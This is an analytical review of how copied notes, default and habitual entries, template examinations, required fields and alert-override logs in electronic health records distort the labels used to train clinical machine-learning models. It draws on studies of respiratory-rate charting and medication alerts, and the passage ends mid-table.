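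Most research on noisy notes concerns other kinds of error. In *Assessing the Impact of the Quality of Textual Data on Feature Representation*, Sarwar, Yepes and Cavedon (2025) used a language model to add errors to the notes of 35,774 intensive care patients, then predicted who would die. Performance held up when fewer than 10% of the words or word fragments contained errors, and fell significantly at higher rates. In a second dataset, from Australian care homes, about 8% of the text already contained errors, and the researchers saw no major drop in performance.

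Such results sometimes help show how much bad spelling a model can tolerate, but they have little bearing on copying, because a copied sentence can be correctly spelled and grammatical and still describe the wrong day. The errors were also in the inputs and did not affect the label, which was death. Koo (2025) likewise corrupted the input text from which language models predicted the diagnoses at a patient's next visit.

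None of these experiments compared a model trained on labels extracted from copied notes with one trained on labels that someone had checked day by day. There is fairly good evidence that models can handle copied text in their inputs, but almost no direct evidence about copied text in their labels. The case that it does harm there is based on worked examples like the one above and on error counts like those from Oregon.

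### The case for copying

The Penn researchers defend copying as a response to badly designed software. Most record systems have no single page for keeping a patient's history up to date, so clinicians must copy the old note and add to it. The researchers warned, EHRIntelligence reported, that restricting copying without other changes could scatter information across hundreds of separate notes. Hospital leaders in the Seattle study valued notes as a collective memory that saved doctors from starting again each day.

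Copying may also raise the sensitivity of training labels for lasting conditions. If a developer wants to know whether a patient has ever had a stroke, copying increases the chance that any given note contains the answer, since a fresh note about a broken wrist might not mention the stroke. But copying preserves a mistaken diagnosis for years if nobody corrects it.

Copied text is harder to defend as a source of labels that can change from day to day, such as whether a patient is improving or still on a drug. It gives doctors continuity, but a model trained on it gets the previous day's status as the current label. A doctor on the ward can check the patient or the monitor and disregard the old line, but a program that reads only the note can't make that check.

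Grattan and colleagues cite research linking hospital bans on copying to fewer readmissions, but add that bans have not proved a lasting solution. A ban also would not fix the years of notes that developers already have.

### Notes drafted by AI

AI scribes may reduce copying by giving clinicians a new draft of each note. In *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload*, Kashiouris, Miner and colleagues (2026) studied one such tool in 14 emergency departments of a Virginia health system. Clinicians used it for 26,583 of the 315,242 notes they wrote between May 2024 and June 2025. After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers estimated that 9.4% of the AI-assisted notes contained copied text, compared with 18.3% of the others.

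Clinicians chose when to use the tool, and they may have avoided it for patients whose long histories made copying more likely. Emergency departments also have less copying to prevent. Fewer than one in five of their ordinary notes contained any copied text, whereas all 173 notes in the Oregon sample did. Grattan and colleagues point out that an intensive care unit is harder for a scribe to work in because of background noise, frequent interruptions and people from several professions talking on rounds.

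Kashiouris and colleagues did not check whether the AI-assisted notes were accurate, left anything out, or contained invented findings. In another study, reported by HealthDay (2026), 30 people rated notes on five standardized primary care cases and gave lower scores to notes from 11 AI scribes than to notes from 18 human note takers. *Why AI scribes are a malpractice risk, according to experts* (Brady, 2026) reports experts' warnings that the tools' mistakes can be hard to detect.

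A lower rate of copying is weak evidence that AI-drafted notes would make better labels. A copied sentence was often true when someone first wrote it, so a developer who can trace its origin may be able to recover a correct label with an earlier date. A finding invented by an AI scribe was never true, so tracing its origin can't recover a correct label. If a clinician signs the draft and copies it into the next note, the invented finding will look like any other part of the patient's history.

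## What required fields and default entries record

A copied sentence usually describes something a clinician once saw, but a form entry may be made without any observation. If a developer counts every "normal" as evidence of health, such entries become negative labels.

### Four routes to the same kind of entry

Suppose the 70-year-old woman with pneumonia passes through several forms on her first day in hospital.

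| Mechanism | What happens | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-filled value | The admission form opens with an answer already selected, and the nurse leaves it | Never smoked |
| Template | The doctor's shortcut inserts a full set of normal findings, including some the doctor didn't check | Throat normal |
| Placeholder | The order screen demands a source of infection, and the doctor picks the top option to get past it | Urinary infection |
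| Habitual value | A nursing assistant writes the usual number without counting | 18 breaths a minute |

Any of these entries could be correct by chance, and in a dataset they all look like careful entries. A system log may show that nobody touched the smoking field, and template text recurs word for word in other patients' notes. But a person chose the placeholder and the habitual value, so the log looks the same as it would for an honest answer. An audit can detect those two only by testing whether one value appears too often across many patients.

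Pre-filled values can affect treatment as well as records. The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Authority (2013) analyzed 324 reports of errors involving software defaults, of which 200 concerned a wrong time and 71 a wrong dose. Staff had often failed to change a default, but in some cases the software had overwritten what they entered or filled in a field they had left blank. In one report, a default stop time canceled an antibiotic and the patient's temperature spiked. A developer who took the end of an antibiotic order as a sign of recovery would wrongly label that patient as recovered. The reports can't show how common such errors are, because they include only errors that somebody noticed and reported.

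### Breathing at 18 or 20

The best-studied habitual value is the respiratory rate, the number of breaths a patient takes in a minute. Machines usually measure heart rate, but staff are supposed to count breaths by watching or listening to the chest for at least 30 seconds. In *Is everyone really breathing 20 times a minute?*, Badawy, Nguyen and Clark (2017) examined the rates recorded during 36,966 stays at six hospitals. The highest recorded rate was either 18 or 20 on 75% of hospital days, and the highest and lowest rates were identical on 26%. The same patients' heart rates roughly followed a bell curve.

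The records of sicker patients varied only a little more. On admission, the standard deviation of the highest respiratory rate was 27% of the mean for patients with heart or lung conditions, such as pneumonia or heart failure, and 25% for the others. Of 352 patients with respiratory failure, at least half had no recorded rate above 20 on the day before they moved to intensive care.

Badawy and colleagues did not independently measure anyone's breathing, so they inferred the inaccuracy from the pattern. Keshvani, Berger and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Respiratory Rate Accuracy in the Hospital*, checked it directly on one ward in Dallas. Investigators made 100 counts of patients' breaths, each within 30 minutes of the nursing assistants' routine rounds. The assistants recorded a median of 18 breaths per minute, while the investigators counted a median of 12. The assistants' figures were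 within two breaths of the investigators' count 36% of the time. The assistants said they lacked the time to watch a patient's chest and had no timer.

Some clustering has a more innocent cause in the way nurses count breaths. A nurse who counts for 30 seconds and doubles the result can record only even numbers, and one who counts for 15 seconds and multiplies by four can record 20 or 24 but nothing between. Fogarty, West and colleagues analyzed 843,006 readings from Covid-19 patients in Nottingham, England, in *Error in respiratory rate measurement by direct observation*. They found 125,149 readings of 20 and 10,312 of 21, compared with the 98,406 and 32,395 expected from a bell curve.

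The gap at 21 coincides with a threshold in the National Early Warning Score (NEWS), which British hospitals use to spot deteriorating patients. A respiratory rate of 21 scores two points and a rate of 20 scores none. *Comparison of manual and automated respiratory rate measurements on hospital wards* (Gonem, Stones and colleagues, 2025) reports the same gap on three Nottingham wards and notes that the extra points can require a nurse to call for medical help. Some nurses may therefore prefer to write 20. But odd numbers in general were scarce in the Covid-19 data, so rounding probably explains much of the gap.

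### Who gets a real count

Staff probably don't write a respiratory rate of 18 for patients at random, so the error is unlikely to be close to constant-rate noise. *Robust Non-Contact Monitoring of Respiratory Rate using a Depth Camera* describes a study of 79 nurses in which charts quite often contained a rate that nobody had assessed. Nurses gave counting breaths a higher priority if the patient was a child, had a history of respiratory illness or was visibly struggling to breathe.

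The Chicago ward study, *Accuracy Comparisons between Manual and Automated Respiratory Rate for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (Churpek, Snyder and colleagues, 2018), provides similar evidence. Patients on a cancer ward wore a device that recorded their breathing and heart rate every 15 minutes. The researchers paired 1,402 charted readings from 51 admissions with the device's most recent values. The two sources agreed well on heart rate (correlation 0.86) but poorly on respiratory rate (0.38).

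Yet the charted rates predicted a move to intensive care within 24 hours better than the device readings did, with an AUROC of 0.67 against 0.60. The two performed about equally up to 18 breaths a minute, but the charted rates performed better above that. A charted rate over 22 identified 45% of the readings that preceded a transfer, with 84% specificity. A device reading over 26 had similar specificity (81%) but identified only 22%.

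Churpek and colleagues suggest that nurses write a standard respiratory rate for patients who look well and count breaths for those who worry them. A charted rate of 26 would then mean that the patient was breathing fast and that a nurse was concerned enough to count. The device may also have picked up brief changes caused by movement or emotion.

The evidence is thin, because only five patients went to intensive care and the analysis treated repeated readings from the same patient as independent. Gonem and colleagues cite another study with the opposite result, in which automatic readings predicted death in hospital and charted ones did not. The nurses' selective counting is therefore a plausible but unproven explanation. It also can't be the full explanation, because the six-hospital study found so many ordinary rates just before patients went to intensive care.

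### Labels computed from charted numbers

Developers often compute a label from measurements instead of using a clinician's diagnosis, which avoids the billing problems described earlier. But the label can be wrong if a measurement was entered out of habit. Suppose the woman with pneumonia has a temperature of 38.5°C, a normal heart rate, blood pressure and white cell count, and a clear mind. She is breathing 24 times a minute, but the assistant writes 18. The table applies three common rules, using the cutoffs listed in *Accuracy and interobserver-agreement of respiratory rate measurements by healthcare professionals*.

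| Rule | Points for a rate of 24 | Points for a rate of 18 | Effect on her label |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIRS, an older screen for sepsis | 1 | 0 | Total falls from 2 to 1, so she no longer meets the criteria |
| qSOFA, a newer one | 1 | 0 | Total falls from 1 to 0, negative either way |
| NEWS | 2 | 0 | Total falls by 2 |

A developer who defines sepsis as an infection with at least two SIRS points would label her negative. A wrong entry can also make a patient look slightly sicker than she is. The Modified Early Warning Score assigns no points for a respiratory rate of 9 to 14 and one point for a rate of 15 to 20, so a patient who breathes 12 times a minute but is charted at 18 gets an extra point.

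Rounding and habit affect a label based on a respiratory-rate cutoff differently. Counting breaths for 30 seconds and doubling the result turns a true rate of 21 into 20 or 22, so it mislabels patients close to the cutoff, where errors do the least harm to a model's ranking. An 18 entered out of habit can just as easily replace a true 24 or 30, and the error then depends on whether anyone thought the patient's breaths were worth counting.

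*The accuracy and feasibility of respiratory rate measurements*, a small study of family doctors, gives an idea of the size of the effect. Doctors who counted breaths identified 86% of patients with a rate of 22 or more breaths per minute, while those who estimated identified 43%. Suppose 1,000 hospital patients are breathing that fast, and staff count for the 500 who look ill and estimate for the 500 who look comfortable. The chart would show a fast rate for 430 of the first group and 215 of the second. Patients who look ill would make up two thirds of the positive labels but half of the true cases. A model trained on those labels would give a comfortable-looking patient half the score of an ill-looking one with the same true risk.

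When a nurse's impression of how ill a patient looks influences the charted respiratory rate, that rate can be a better input for a model but a worse label. A model trained to predict it learns that a patient who breathes fast without looking ill is fine.

Keshvani and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that charting habits change a label. They attached stopwatches to one ward's equipment carts and taught the assistants to count breaths while the blood pressure machine ran. The accuracy of the breathing rates rose from 36% to 58%. The share of stays in which a patient met exactly two SIRS criteria, one of them fast breathing, fell by 7.8 percentage points compared with two other wards (95% confidence interval 2.2 to 13.5). The share of stays meeting SIRS for any reason fell by 3.2 points, which could be chance.

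The error also varied with the assistant who recorded the rate. After the training, most of the 11 assistants recorded a wider range of rates, but three kept a narrow range and moved it down by several breaths, so they may have adopted a new habitual number. A label that depends on the assistant can't have a constant error rate across wards or shifts. None of these respiratory-rate studies compared a model trained on charted rates with one trained on counted rates, so the harm to a model is inferred from the errors in the labels.

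### When "normal" means "not examined"

Templates can record examination steps that doctors didn't perform, just as habit can produce breathing rates that no one counted. US emergency doctors have had a financial reason to document a thorough examination since 1995, when Medicare tied payment to documentation. In *Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians’ Observed Behavior*, Berdahl, Moran and colleagues (2019) compared doctors' notes with what the doctors did. Observers shadowed nine trainee doctors through 180 visits at two emergency departments, recording the conversations and noting each examination step performed. The doctors believed the study was about how they used their time.

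Notes typically documented questions about symptoms in 14 body systems, such as the heart or the skin, but the recordings typically supported five. The researchers confirmed 38.5% of the documented symptom reviews and 53.2% of the documented examinations that an observer could have seen. More than half of the notes included a statement that all other systems were negative, which the researchers counted as a claim to have asked about all 14. When they ignored that statement, the confirmed share of symptom reviews rose to 54.2%.

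The unconfirmed examinations were mostly of body parts unrelated to the patient's complaint.

| Reason for visit | Ear, nose and throat exams not confirmed | Heart and lung exams not confirmed | Abdominal or genitourinary exams not confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ear, nose or throat | 0 of 8 | 2 of 7 | 3 of 5 |
| Chest pain or shortness of breath | 22 of 26 | 4 of 38 | 13 of 39 |
| Abdominal or genitourinary | 27 of 33 | 8 of 45 | 3 of 55 |

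The doctors nearly always examined the part that hurt, so the error in the notes depends on why the patient came. Suppose 1,000 people with abdominal pain have a throat examination in their notes, and 50 of them have a throat problem. If doctors skipped 82% of those examinations, as in the table, and the template entered "normal" each time, the notes would miss 41 of the 50 problems.

The label would still have a high negative predictive value (96%), because 950 of the 991 throats recorded as normal would be normal. But its sensitivity would be 18%, compared with nearly 100% among patients who came in with a sore throat. A model trained on it would underestimate how common throat disease is in people who don't complain of a sore throat. Positive-unlabeled learning doesn't solve the problem by itself, because the entry is filled in as "normal" whether or not anyone looked.

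The study's nine trainees came from one residency program and can't represent emergency doctors in general. Three others withdrew their data after learning the study's purpose. Observers may have missed a quick glance at a patient's throat, and the supervising doctor, who also signed each note, may have done an examination that nobody observed. But the researchers resolved ambiguous symptoms in the doctors' favor, and pairs of raters agreed more than 90% of the time. The visits date from 2016 to 2018, when Medicare was reconsidering its documentation rules, so the habit may have changed since. The study also measured only whether an examination took place, not how many wrong findings resulted.

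### Required fields that people answer accurately

The evidence for trusting recorded labels is stronger for required fields. Since 2024, a hard stop in the ordering software at the Cleveland Clinic's hospitals has required prescribers to name the source of infection before most antibiotic orders can go through. In *Evaluation of antimicrobial orders with expanded indication for use*, Carlone, Wesolowski and colleagues (2026) checked 500 random orders and found that the chosen source matched the chart in 95%. Prescribers typed their own answer in only 3% of orders, and the researchers saw no sign that they did so to get around the hard stop.

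A required field can match the clinician's note more often than billing codes do. *Impact of mandatory indications for outpatient antibiotic orders on accurate tracking* (Oertli, Staub and colleagues, 2024) examined 644 visits to walk-in clinics in Tennessee. The reason clinicians had to select for an antibiotic matched the diagnosis in the note 95.2% of the time, while the visit's diagnosis codes matched it 87.7% of the time. Both studies used the clinicians' own notes as the reference standard, so they measured consistency, not whether the patient had the infection.

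Accuracy was lower in *Documentation of indications*, which covered patients aged 18 or younger. The selected reason agreed with the note for 41% of orders for one antibiotic and 46% for another. Carlone and colleagues cite a review of 14 studies with a median accuracy of 78%, and credit their own result partly to simple options such as "respiratory". But developers can't tell from "respiratory" whether a patient had pneumonia or bronchitis. *Indication documentation and indication-based prescribing within electronic prescribing systems* (Feather, Appelbaum and colleagues, 2023) reports that prescribers find long drop-down lists a barrier, and that some use workarounds when they lack time or knowledge.

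The wording of a menu can also influence which answer clinicians choose. The Tennessee menu described bronchitis as a condition for which antibiotics are "typically not indicated". Oertli and colleagues suspect that this led some clinicians to choose another reason, although the drop in agreement for bronchitis was small enough to be due to chance. The wording of the menus that ask doctors why they are dismissing an alert could have a similar effect.

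The Cleveland result doesn't apply to pre-filled values. Carlone and colleagues excluded order sets, which are bundles of orders for a common situation, because the software had already selected the source. A developer who pooled all the hospital's antibiotic orders would mix answers that prescribers chose with defaults they accepted, and the 95% would apply only to the chosen answers.

### Smoking status and missing values

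Answers to routine background questions can be much less reliable. *Invitation strategies and participation in a community-based lung cancer screening programme* compared UK family doctors' records with what people said about themselves. Among 4,616 respondents whose latest code was "never smoked", 16% said they had smoked. Older codes were not a safe correction, because about half of the people whose only smoking code was an old one said they had never smoked.

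In *Utilisation of primary care electronic patient records*, 10.3% of the people invited to another UK screening program were most recently coded as "never smoker" despite an earlier code for smoking. The share ranged from 0.7% to 50% across practices, and the odds were nearly ten times as high for people of Bangladeshi ethnicity as for white British people. The published figures don't show whether staff accepted a default, clicked past a prompt or misunderstood the answer. Whatever the cause, a "never smoked" label built from these records would be wrong more often at some practices and for some ethnic groups.

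Developers can add further errors by filling blanks with defaults of their own. *Association of smoking status with hospitalisation for COVID-19* compared 444 patients who had Covid-19 with 211 who had been in the same UK hospitals with other respiratory viruses a year earlier. The summary record gave no smoking status for 7% of the Covid-19 patients and 75% of the others. Among the patients with no recorded status, 6 in the Covid-19 group and 23 in the smaller comparison group were current smokers. A developer who filled every blank with "never smoked" would make smoking look more closely linked to Covid-19 than it was.

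In Michigan's ambulance records, age was missing or invalid 17.9% of the time and body temperature 95.2% of the time, according to *Data missingness in the Michigan NEMSIS (MI-EMSIS) dataset*. People who work with the system said that crews often enter only the minimum needed to submit a report. If a developer filled in a normal temperature wherever a valid one was missing, about 19 in 20 temperatures in the dataset would be the developer's assumption.

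### Labels from sensors

For some measurements, developers can get labels without using the chart. *Continuous Determination of Respiratory Rate in Hospitalized Patients using Machine Learning* (Kite, Ayers and colleagues, 2025) describes a neural network trained to estimate respiratory rate from the heart tracing that many hospital patients already have. The labels came from bedside monitors that detect breathing through changes in the chest's electrical resistance, and none came from charted rates. The training data covered 17,441 patients and about 239,000 hours.

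The network's estimates differed from the monitors' readings by an average of 0.76 breaths a minute in new patients at the same hospital, and by 1.78 at another hospital. They differed by an average of 1.05 from the readings of a different kind of sensor, which measures exhaled carbon dioxide. The researchers also plotted the charted rates they had left out. Staff usually wrote down the monitor's number when one was running, but the charted rates clustered heavily on even numbers when none was.

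Sensors also make errors. The monitors' readings sometimes jumped above 100 breaths a minute, and some monitors tended to count each breath twice. Gonem and colleagues found that a wearable sensor on the Nottingham wards read an average of 2.5 breaths a minute higher than the nurses' figures, and that the two sets of readings agreed on whether a patient's rate was rising or falling only 56% of the time. They concluded that the sensor needed more development before wide use, though some of the disagreement must come from the nurses' figures.

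Automatic labels also have a selection problem, because hospitals monitor the sickest patients most closely. Kite and colleagues' network is meant for ordinary wards, but about 96% of its training hours came from intensive care. They applied it to 176 patients, mostly on ordinary wards, who needed a breathing tube within four hours of an emergency call. The estimated respiratory rate rose by about 20% on average over the 12 hours before the call, but many patients had a low rate throughout. Some of the normal rates that Badawy and colleagues found before respiratory failure may therefore have been correct.

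## What alert overrides record

Software records alert logs automatically, so they can look more objective than a breathing rate that a busy assistant charted from habit. When a warning requires a click, the log reliably shows what the clinician clicked. Developers trying to reduce useless warnings have used those clicks as labels, assuming that clinicians override the alerts they don't need.

### From an order to a log entry

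Suppose the woman with pneumonia takes amiodarone for an irregular heartbeat, and the antibiotic that set off the warning is levofloxacin. Either drug can disturb the heart's rhythm, and taking both raises the risk. When the doctor enters the order, the software checks it against a database of rules, which hospitals often buy from a vendor. One rule lists this pair of drugs, so the software shows a warning. Other rules cover doses, allergies, pregnancy and kidney function.

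The doctor can pick a different antibiotic or go ahead with the order. She must click through a pop-up to continue, but a passive alert is only a line of text beside the order. If she goes ahead but also orders a heart tracing to check for problems, the log will show an override even though the warning changed the patient's care.

A typical log stores the type and time of the alert, the drugs, the clinician's identity and sometimes a reason. A passive alert produces no click, so researchers have to infer the clinician's response from the order. *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System* (Yoo, Lee and colleagues, 2020) used this method for 102,887 alerts in a Seoul emergency department. It counted a dose alert as overridden if the doctor left the dose unchanged, and an interaction alert as overridden if the doctor ordered both drugs. By these rules, doctors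 overrode 64% of the alerts.

Override rates ranged from 46% to 96% across the 23 studies reviewed in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020). The usual explanation is alert fatigue, in which clinicians who see too many irrelevant warnings stop paying attention to any of them. One of the 20 junior doctors in Australia interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues, 2026) compared dismissing alerts to playing whack-a-mole.

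### Models that predict dismissals

The proposed remedy is to train a model on past alerts, with the clinician's response as the label, and then hide the alerts that clinicians would probably dismiss. One team tried this with alerts about duplicate laboratory orders and estimated that their model could have prevented more than 1,900 alerts while allowing fewer than 200 extra duplicate tests. The label suits this task fairly well, because the alert exists to make the clinician cancel a test, and wrongly hiding it usually leads to only one redundant test.

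In *Machine Learning Approach to Reduce Alert Fatigue*, Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020) used 6,453 prescriptions that had triggered medication alerts at a teaching hospital in Taiwan. The label was whether the physician accepted or rejected the alert. Their best model, a neural network, predicted this label with an AUROC of 0.94. They proposed that the software hide or soften any alert the physician would probably reject, and email each physician a weekly report of all the alerts.

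The model's inputs included the physician's identity as well as the patient's age, sex, diagnosis and drug. If one doctor rejects nearly every alert, the model can learn to predict rejection for that doctor regardless of the drug. A careless doctor would then see fewer warnings than a careful one. The weekly email might reveal some mistakes, but only after the patient had the prescription.

A larger attempt to filter alerts, published in 2022, used about 3.5 million alerts from University of Utah Health and 751 features of the patients, clinicians and orders. Physicians and pharmacists agreed in advance that the filter should hide fewer than 1% of the alerts that users heeded. Within that limit, the best model could have cut alerts by 54%. However, the limit covers only alerts that users heeded. If a user had wrongly dismissed an important warning, hiding the next one like it would count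 as a success under the researchers' measure.

In *The use of artificial intelligence to optimize medication alerts*, Graafsma, Murphy and colleagues (2024) found ten studies of AI for hospital medication alerts up to May 2023. Only the Taiwan and Utah models predicted users' responses, and neither was in use. Nobody had tested any of the ten models at an outside hospital.

Later work at Vanderbilt used overrides more cautiously. According to Vanderbilt University Medical Center's *AI aids efforts to cut nuisance alerts for health care teams* (2024), Siru Liu trained a model on two years of responses to alerts, and the team used its predictions to find ways to improve the alert rules. Medical Xpress (2024) reported that some dismissals had causes beyond the alerts themselves, and that the team was considering a tool for experts to evaluate the model's suggestions. A misleading override does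 less damage when experts review the suggestions, because they can reject a bad one before it affects a patient.

*Learning from Disagreement* (2026) proposes using overrides to train clinical AI. Each override would count as evidence that the clinician preferred a different action from the one the software recommended. These preferences would then train a reward model, which scores possible actions. This training would require some way to distinguish considered overrides from hurried ones.

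### The Seoul chart review

Park, Chae and colleagues (2022), in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses*, sorted 382 alerts into four groups by whether the alert was relevant to the patient and whether the doctor's response was right. The alerts came from the same Seoul emergency department, between August 2019 and June 2020. A physician, a pharmacist and a nurse set the criteria, reviewed patients' records independently and settled disagreements by discussion.

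| | Right response | Wrong response | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant alert | 13 (doctor followed it) | 15 (doctor overrode it) | 0 |
| Irrelevant alert | 340 (doctor overrode it) | 8 (doctor followed it) | 6 |

The label "override" covers both the 340 justified dismissals and the 15 mistaken ones. The label "accepted" also mixes correct decisions with mistaken ones, because in eight cases a doctor wrongly followed an irrelevant alert.

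The researchers sampled 200 alerts logged as overridden and 182 logged as accepted. Only 28 of the 382 alerts (7.3%) were relevant. Relevance was almost unrelated to the logged response, since 14 of the logged overrides (7%) and 14 of the logged acceptances (7.7%) were relevant. In this sample, hiding every logged override would have hidden half of the relevant alerts.

Doctors also reversed many of the acceptances. They dropped an order when the alert appeared, then entered the same order for the same patient within 48 hours. Park and colleagues counted these cases as overrides, which raised the total from 200 to 355. At least 155 of the 182 alerts logged as accepted (85%) were therefore eventually overridden.

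Counting re-orders as overrides greatly improves the label. Of the 27 or fewer alerts that doctors really followed, 13 were relevant, compared with 15 of the 355 overrides (4%). A developer could make this correction by searching the log for repeat orders, without expert review. But the corrected label would still mark 15 of the 28 relevant alerts as useless.

The Utah filter would hide 541 of every 1,000 alerts, and the published figures imply that users had heeded only about one of those. If 7% of the rest were relevant, the same share as among the logged overrides in Seoul, the filter would hide about 38 relevant warnings, and its measured error rate would include none of them. The true number could be much lower, because the two hospitals' alerts differ and the filter may pick out the least relevant overrides, but the log doesn't contain enough information to calculate it.

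The Seoul study has serious limits. The researchers left out drug interactions and chose 20 kinds of alert that doctors often overrode, expecting them to be less relevant. Other alerts could be relevant more often, and overrides could be a better guide to their relevance. The study also found only 28 relevant alerts, so it could have missed a real difference of five percentage points between overridden and accepted alerts, which would be large compared with a relevance rate of 7%.

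The reviewers also often disagreed with each other. Their kappa, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, was 0.47 for whether an alert was relevant and 0.28 for whether the response was right. The studies in Poly and colleagues' review reported 0.79 to 0.97. Random mistakes about relevance would make overrides and acceptances look more alike than they were. The passive alerts didn't collect reasons, so the reviewers had to judge the doctors' decisions without knowing the reasons for them.

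### What clinicians give as their reasons

A developer could try to separate good overrides from bad ones using the reasons clinicians select. In *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records*, Wright, McEvoy and colleagues (2019) collected data on 3.1 million interaction alerts shown at ten US sites in 2016. Clinicians overrode 91% of them and gave a coded reason for 71% of the overrides. The sites offered 177 different reasons in all, with as few as three at one site and 100 at another.

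| Category of reason | Share of overrides with a reason |
|---|---|
| Will monitor or take precautions | 40% |
| Not clinically significant | 20% |
| Benefit outweighs risk | 18% |
| Patient tolerated the drugs before | 6% |
| Dose adjusted | 5% |
| Reason unrelated to drug interactions | 4% |

Only the second category clearly means the alert was useless. A doctor who promises to monitor the patient or adjusts the dose has accepted that the danger is real. In nearly 12,000 overrides, the clinician agreed with the alert, for example by saying she would stop the other drug. But one site supplied two thirds of the reasons, so the percentages mostly reflect that site's menu and habits. Half the sites did not offer "will monitor" or anything like it.

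The stated reason may also be false or empty. Seven of the ten sites offered reasons unrelated to interactions, such as "patient is NOT pregnant", often because they used one menu for every kind of alert. Wright and colleagues suspect that many users pick the top item or a random one to get past the screen. At two Saudi hospitals, 68% of the typed reasons were nonsense such as "CCCC", according to *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*. Typed reasons were rare there, but clinicians gave no reason for 38% of overrides and chose the uninformative "physician approved override" for another 43%.

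The override reason "inaccurate warning" looks like the best label for a bad alert. *Determining Inappropriate Medication Alerts from "Inaccurate Warning" Overrides* (2018) examined its use in the intensive care units of a US academic hospital. Clinicians chose it for 268 of 26,501 overrides (1%), and only 22 of the 493 clinicians who overrode alerts used it. Two reviewers checked 93 of these overrides against the patients' charts.

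| Type of alert | Overrides reviewed | Justified |
|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 48 | 40 (83%) |
| Dose | 30 | 21 (70%) |
| Drug interaction | 15 | 0 |

The recorded reason was a fairly good guide to whether overriding an allergy alert was appropriate, mostly because the patient had already tolerated the drug, but it was no guide for interaction alerts. The reviewers applied a strict standard, counting an override as wrong if the interaction could harm the patient, however rarely. Most of the interaction alerts concerned heart rhythm, and the doctors may have thought that intensive care monitoring made the combination safe. Clinicians changed only one of the 48 allergy entries during the patient's stay, so the same false alert could fire again at the next order.

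For some alerts, most overrides record a plan to follow up later. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* describes a warning about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease, which clinicians overrode 742 times. In 650 of these overrides (88%), they said they would repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient. A model trained to hide this alert would remove a reminder that many of them apparently meant to act on. The log can't show how many did. Wright and colleagues point out that clinicians usually have to order a promised precaution separately, which makes it easy to forget.

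People can also dismiss an accurate alert because it appears at the wrong time. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* gives the example of a prompt to verify a patient's home medicines, which fires if a physician opens the task before the pharmacist has finished. The sensible fix is to show the prompt later, but a model trained only on the dismissals would learn to hide it.

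### Overrides vary with the patient and the clinician

In the Seoul emergency department, Yoo and colleagues found that doctors overrode 57.1% of alerts for the most severely ill patients and 68.6% for the least ill. The rate rose with each step down the five severity levels, and the pattern remained after the researchers adjusted for the doctor, the patient's complaint, the drug and the type of alert. Doctors overrode 86% of alerts for patients with cuts, compared with 49% for those with nausea or vomiting. Trainee doctors overrode 64% of their alerts, and senior faculty overrode 56%.

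These differences could mean that alerts are more relevant for sicker patients, in which case overrides carry useful information. They could also mean that doctors read alerts more carefully when a patient is in danger. Some of the doctors Newton and colleagues interviewed said they did this, while others said that complex patients tired them by triggering more alerts. If attention explains the pattern, overrides have the same fault as charted breathing rates, and a filter trained on them would hide more of the relevant warnings about patients who look well.

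A more reassuring example comes from an alert about common painkillers such as ibuprofen, for patients with a gene variant that slows the drugs' breakdown. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* reports that clinicians overrode 60% of the alerts for patients who had taken such a painkiller before, and its published counts imply a rate of only 4% for everyone else. Override rates also ranged from 4% in emergency care to 57% in rheumatology, but this may be because rheumatologists have more patients who already take these drugs, not because departments have different habits. Earlier use doesn't prove that a drug is safe, but it is a clinical reason to override, and a model could properly learn it.

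### The case for hiding alerts anyway

Most overrides are probably justified. In the Seoul sample, 340 of 355 were, and in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, a study of US primary care, reviewers approved 68% of 496 overrides of interaction alerts. In Poly and colleagues' review, the share of justified overrides ranged from 29% to 100% overall, but started at 63% for allergy alerts. A developer who treats overridden allergy alerts as useless would usually be right.

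Defenders can also argue that hiding an alert does no harm if the doctor would have ignored it, and that the 15 relevant alerts doctors overrode in Seoul were therefore already failing to protect anyone. This argument is strong when a doctor clicks without reading, but weaker when the doctor reads the warning, keeps the drug and orders an ECG. Some of Newton and colleagues' interviewees said that even an alert they quickly overrode could be useful, because it made them think for a moment.

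The defenders mainly hope that showing fewer alerts would make clinicians pay more attention to the rest. Knight (2019) tested this by removing interaction alerts of intermediate severity. Acceptance rose from 5.3% to 7.4% of alerts, a relative increase of 39.6%. The rate could have risen without any change in attention if the removed alerts were the ones clinicians accepted least often. The result offers some support for the idea, but clinicians still overrode more than nine in ten alerts.

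If attention does recover, the developer's choice of label matters a great deal. In the Seoul sample, a perfect filter based on one label would hide every alert doctors overrode, while a perfect filter based on the other would hide every irrelevant alert.

| Filter | Alerts still shown | Relevant alerts among them |
|---|---|---|
| None | 382 | 28 |
| Hides every override | 27 or fewer | 13 |
| Hides every irrelevant alert | 28 | 28 |

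Both filters remove about 93% of the alerts, so they should relieve fatigue about equally. But the first filter, which is trained on overrides, hides the 15 relevant warnings that doctors used to miss, while the second still shows them, so a more attentive doctor could act on them. A real filter trained on overrides would let some of these warnings through, but the more accurately it predicted doctors' responses, the fewer it would let through.

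### Systems that use other labels

The systems that hospitals have recently reported using mostly try to predict something other than whether a user will dismiss an alert. *SmartAlert* (Liang, 2025) describes a machine-learning alert for repeat laboratory tests that are unlikely to give useful information. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) warns that models based on users' responses may perpetuate poor decisions. It looks instead for evidence in the record that the patient has tolerated the drug, which is a reason to drop the alert whether or not anyone has overridden it.

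Sheba Medical Center in Israel uses MedAware, which looks for likely prescription errors. *Partnerships to advance patient safety and address preventable harm* reports that MedAware generated nearly 100 times fewer alerts than the hospital's older rule-based system, and that its alerts were five times as relevant and caused over eight times as many prescribing changes. The figures in Graafsma and colleagues' review show that the comparisons of relevance and prescribing changes are per alert. The approximate results per 1,000 prescriptions were as follows.

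| | Older system | MedAware |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 371 | 4 |
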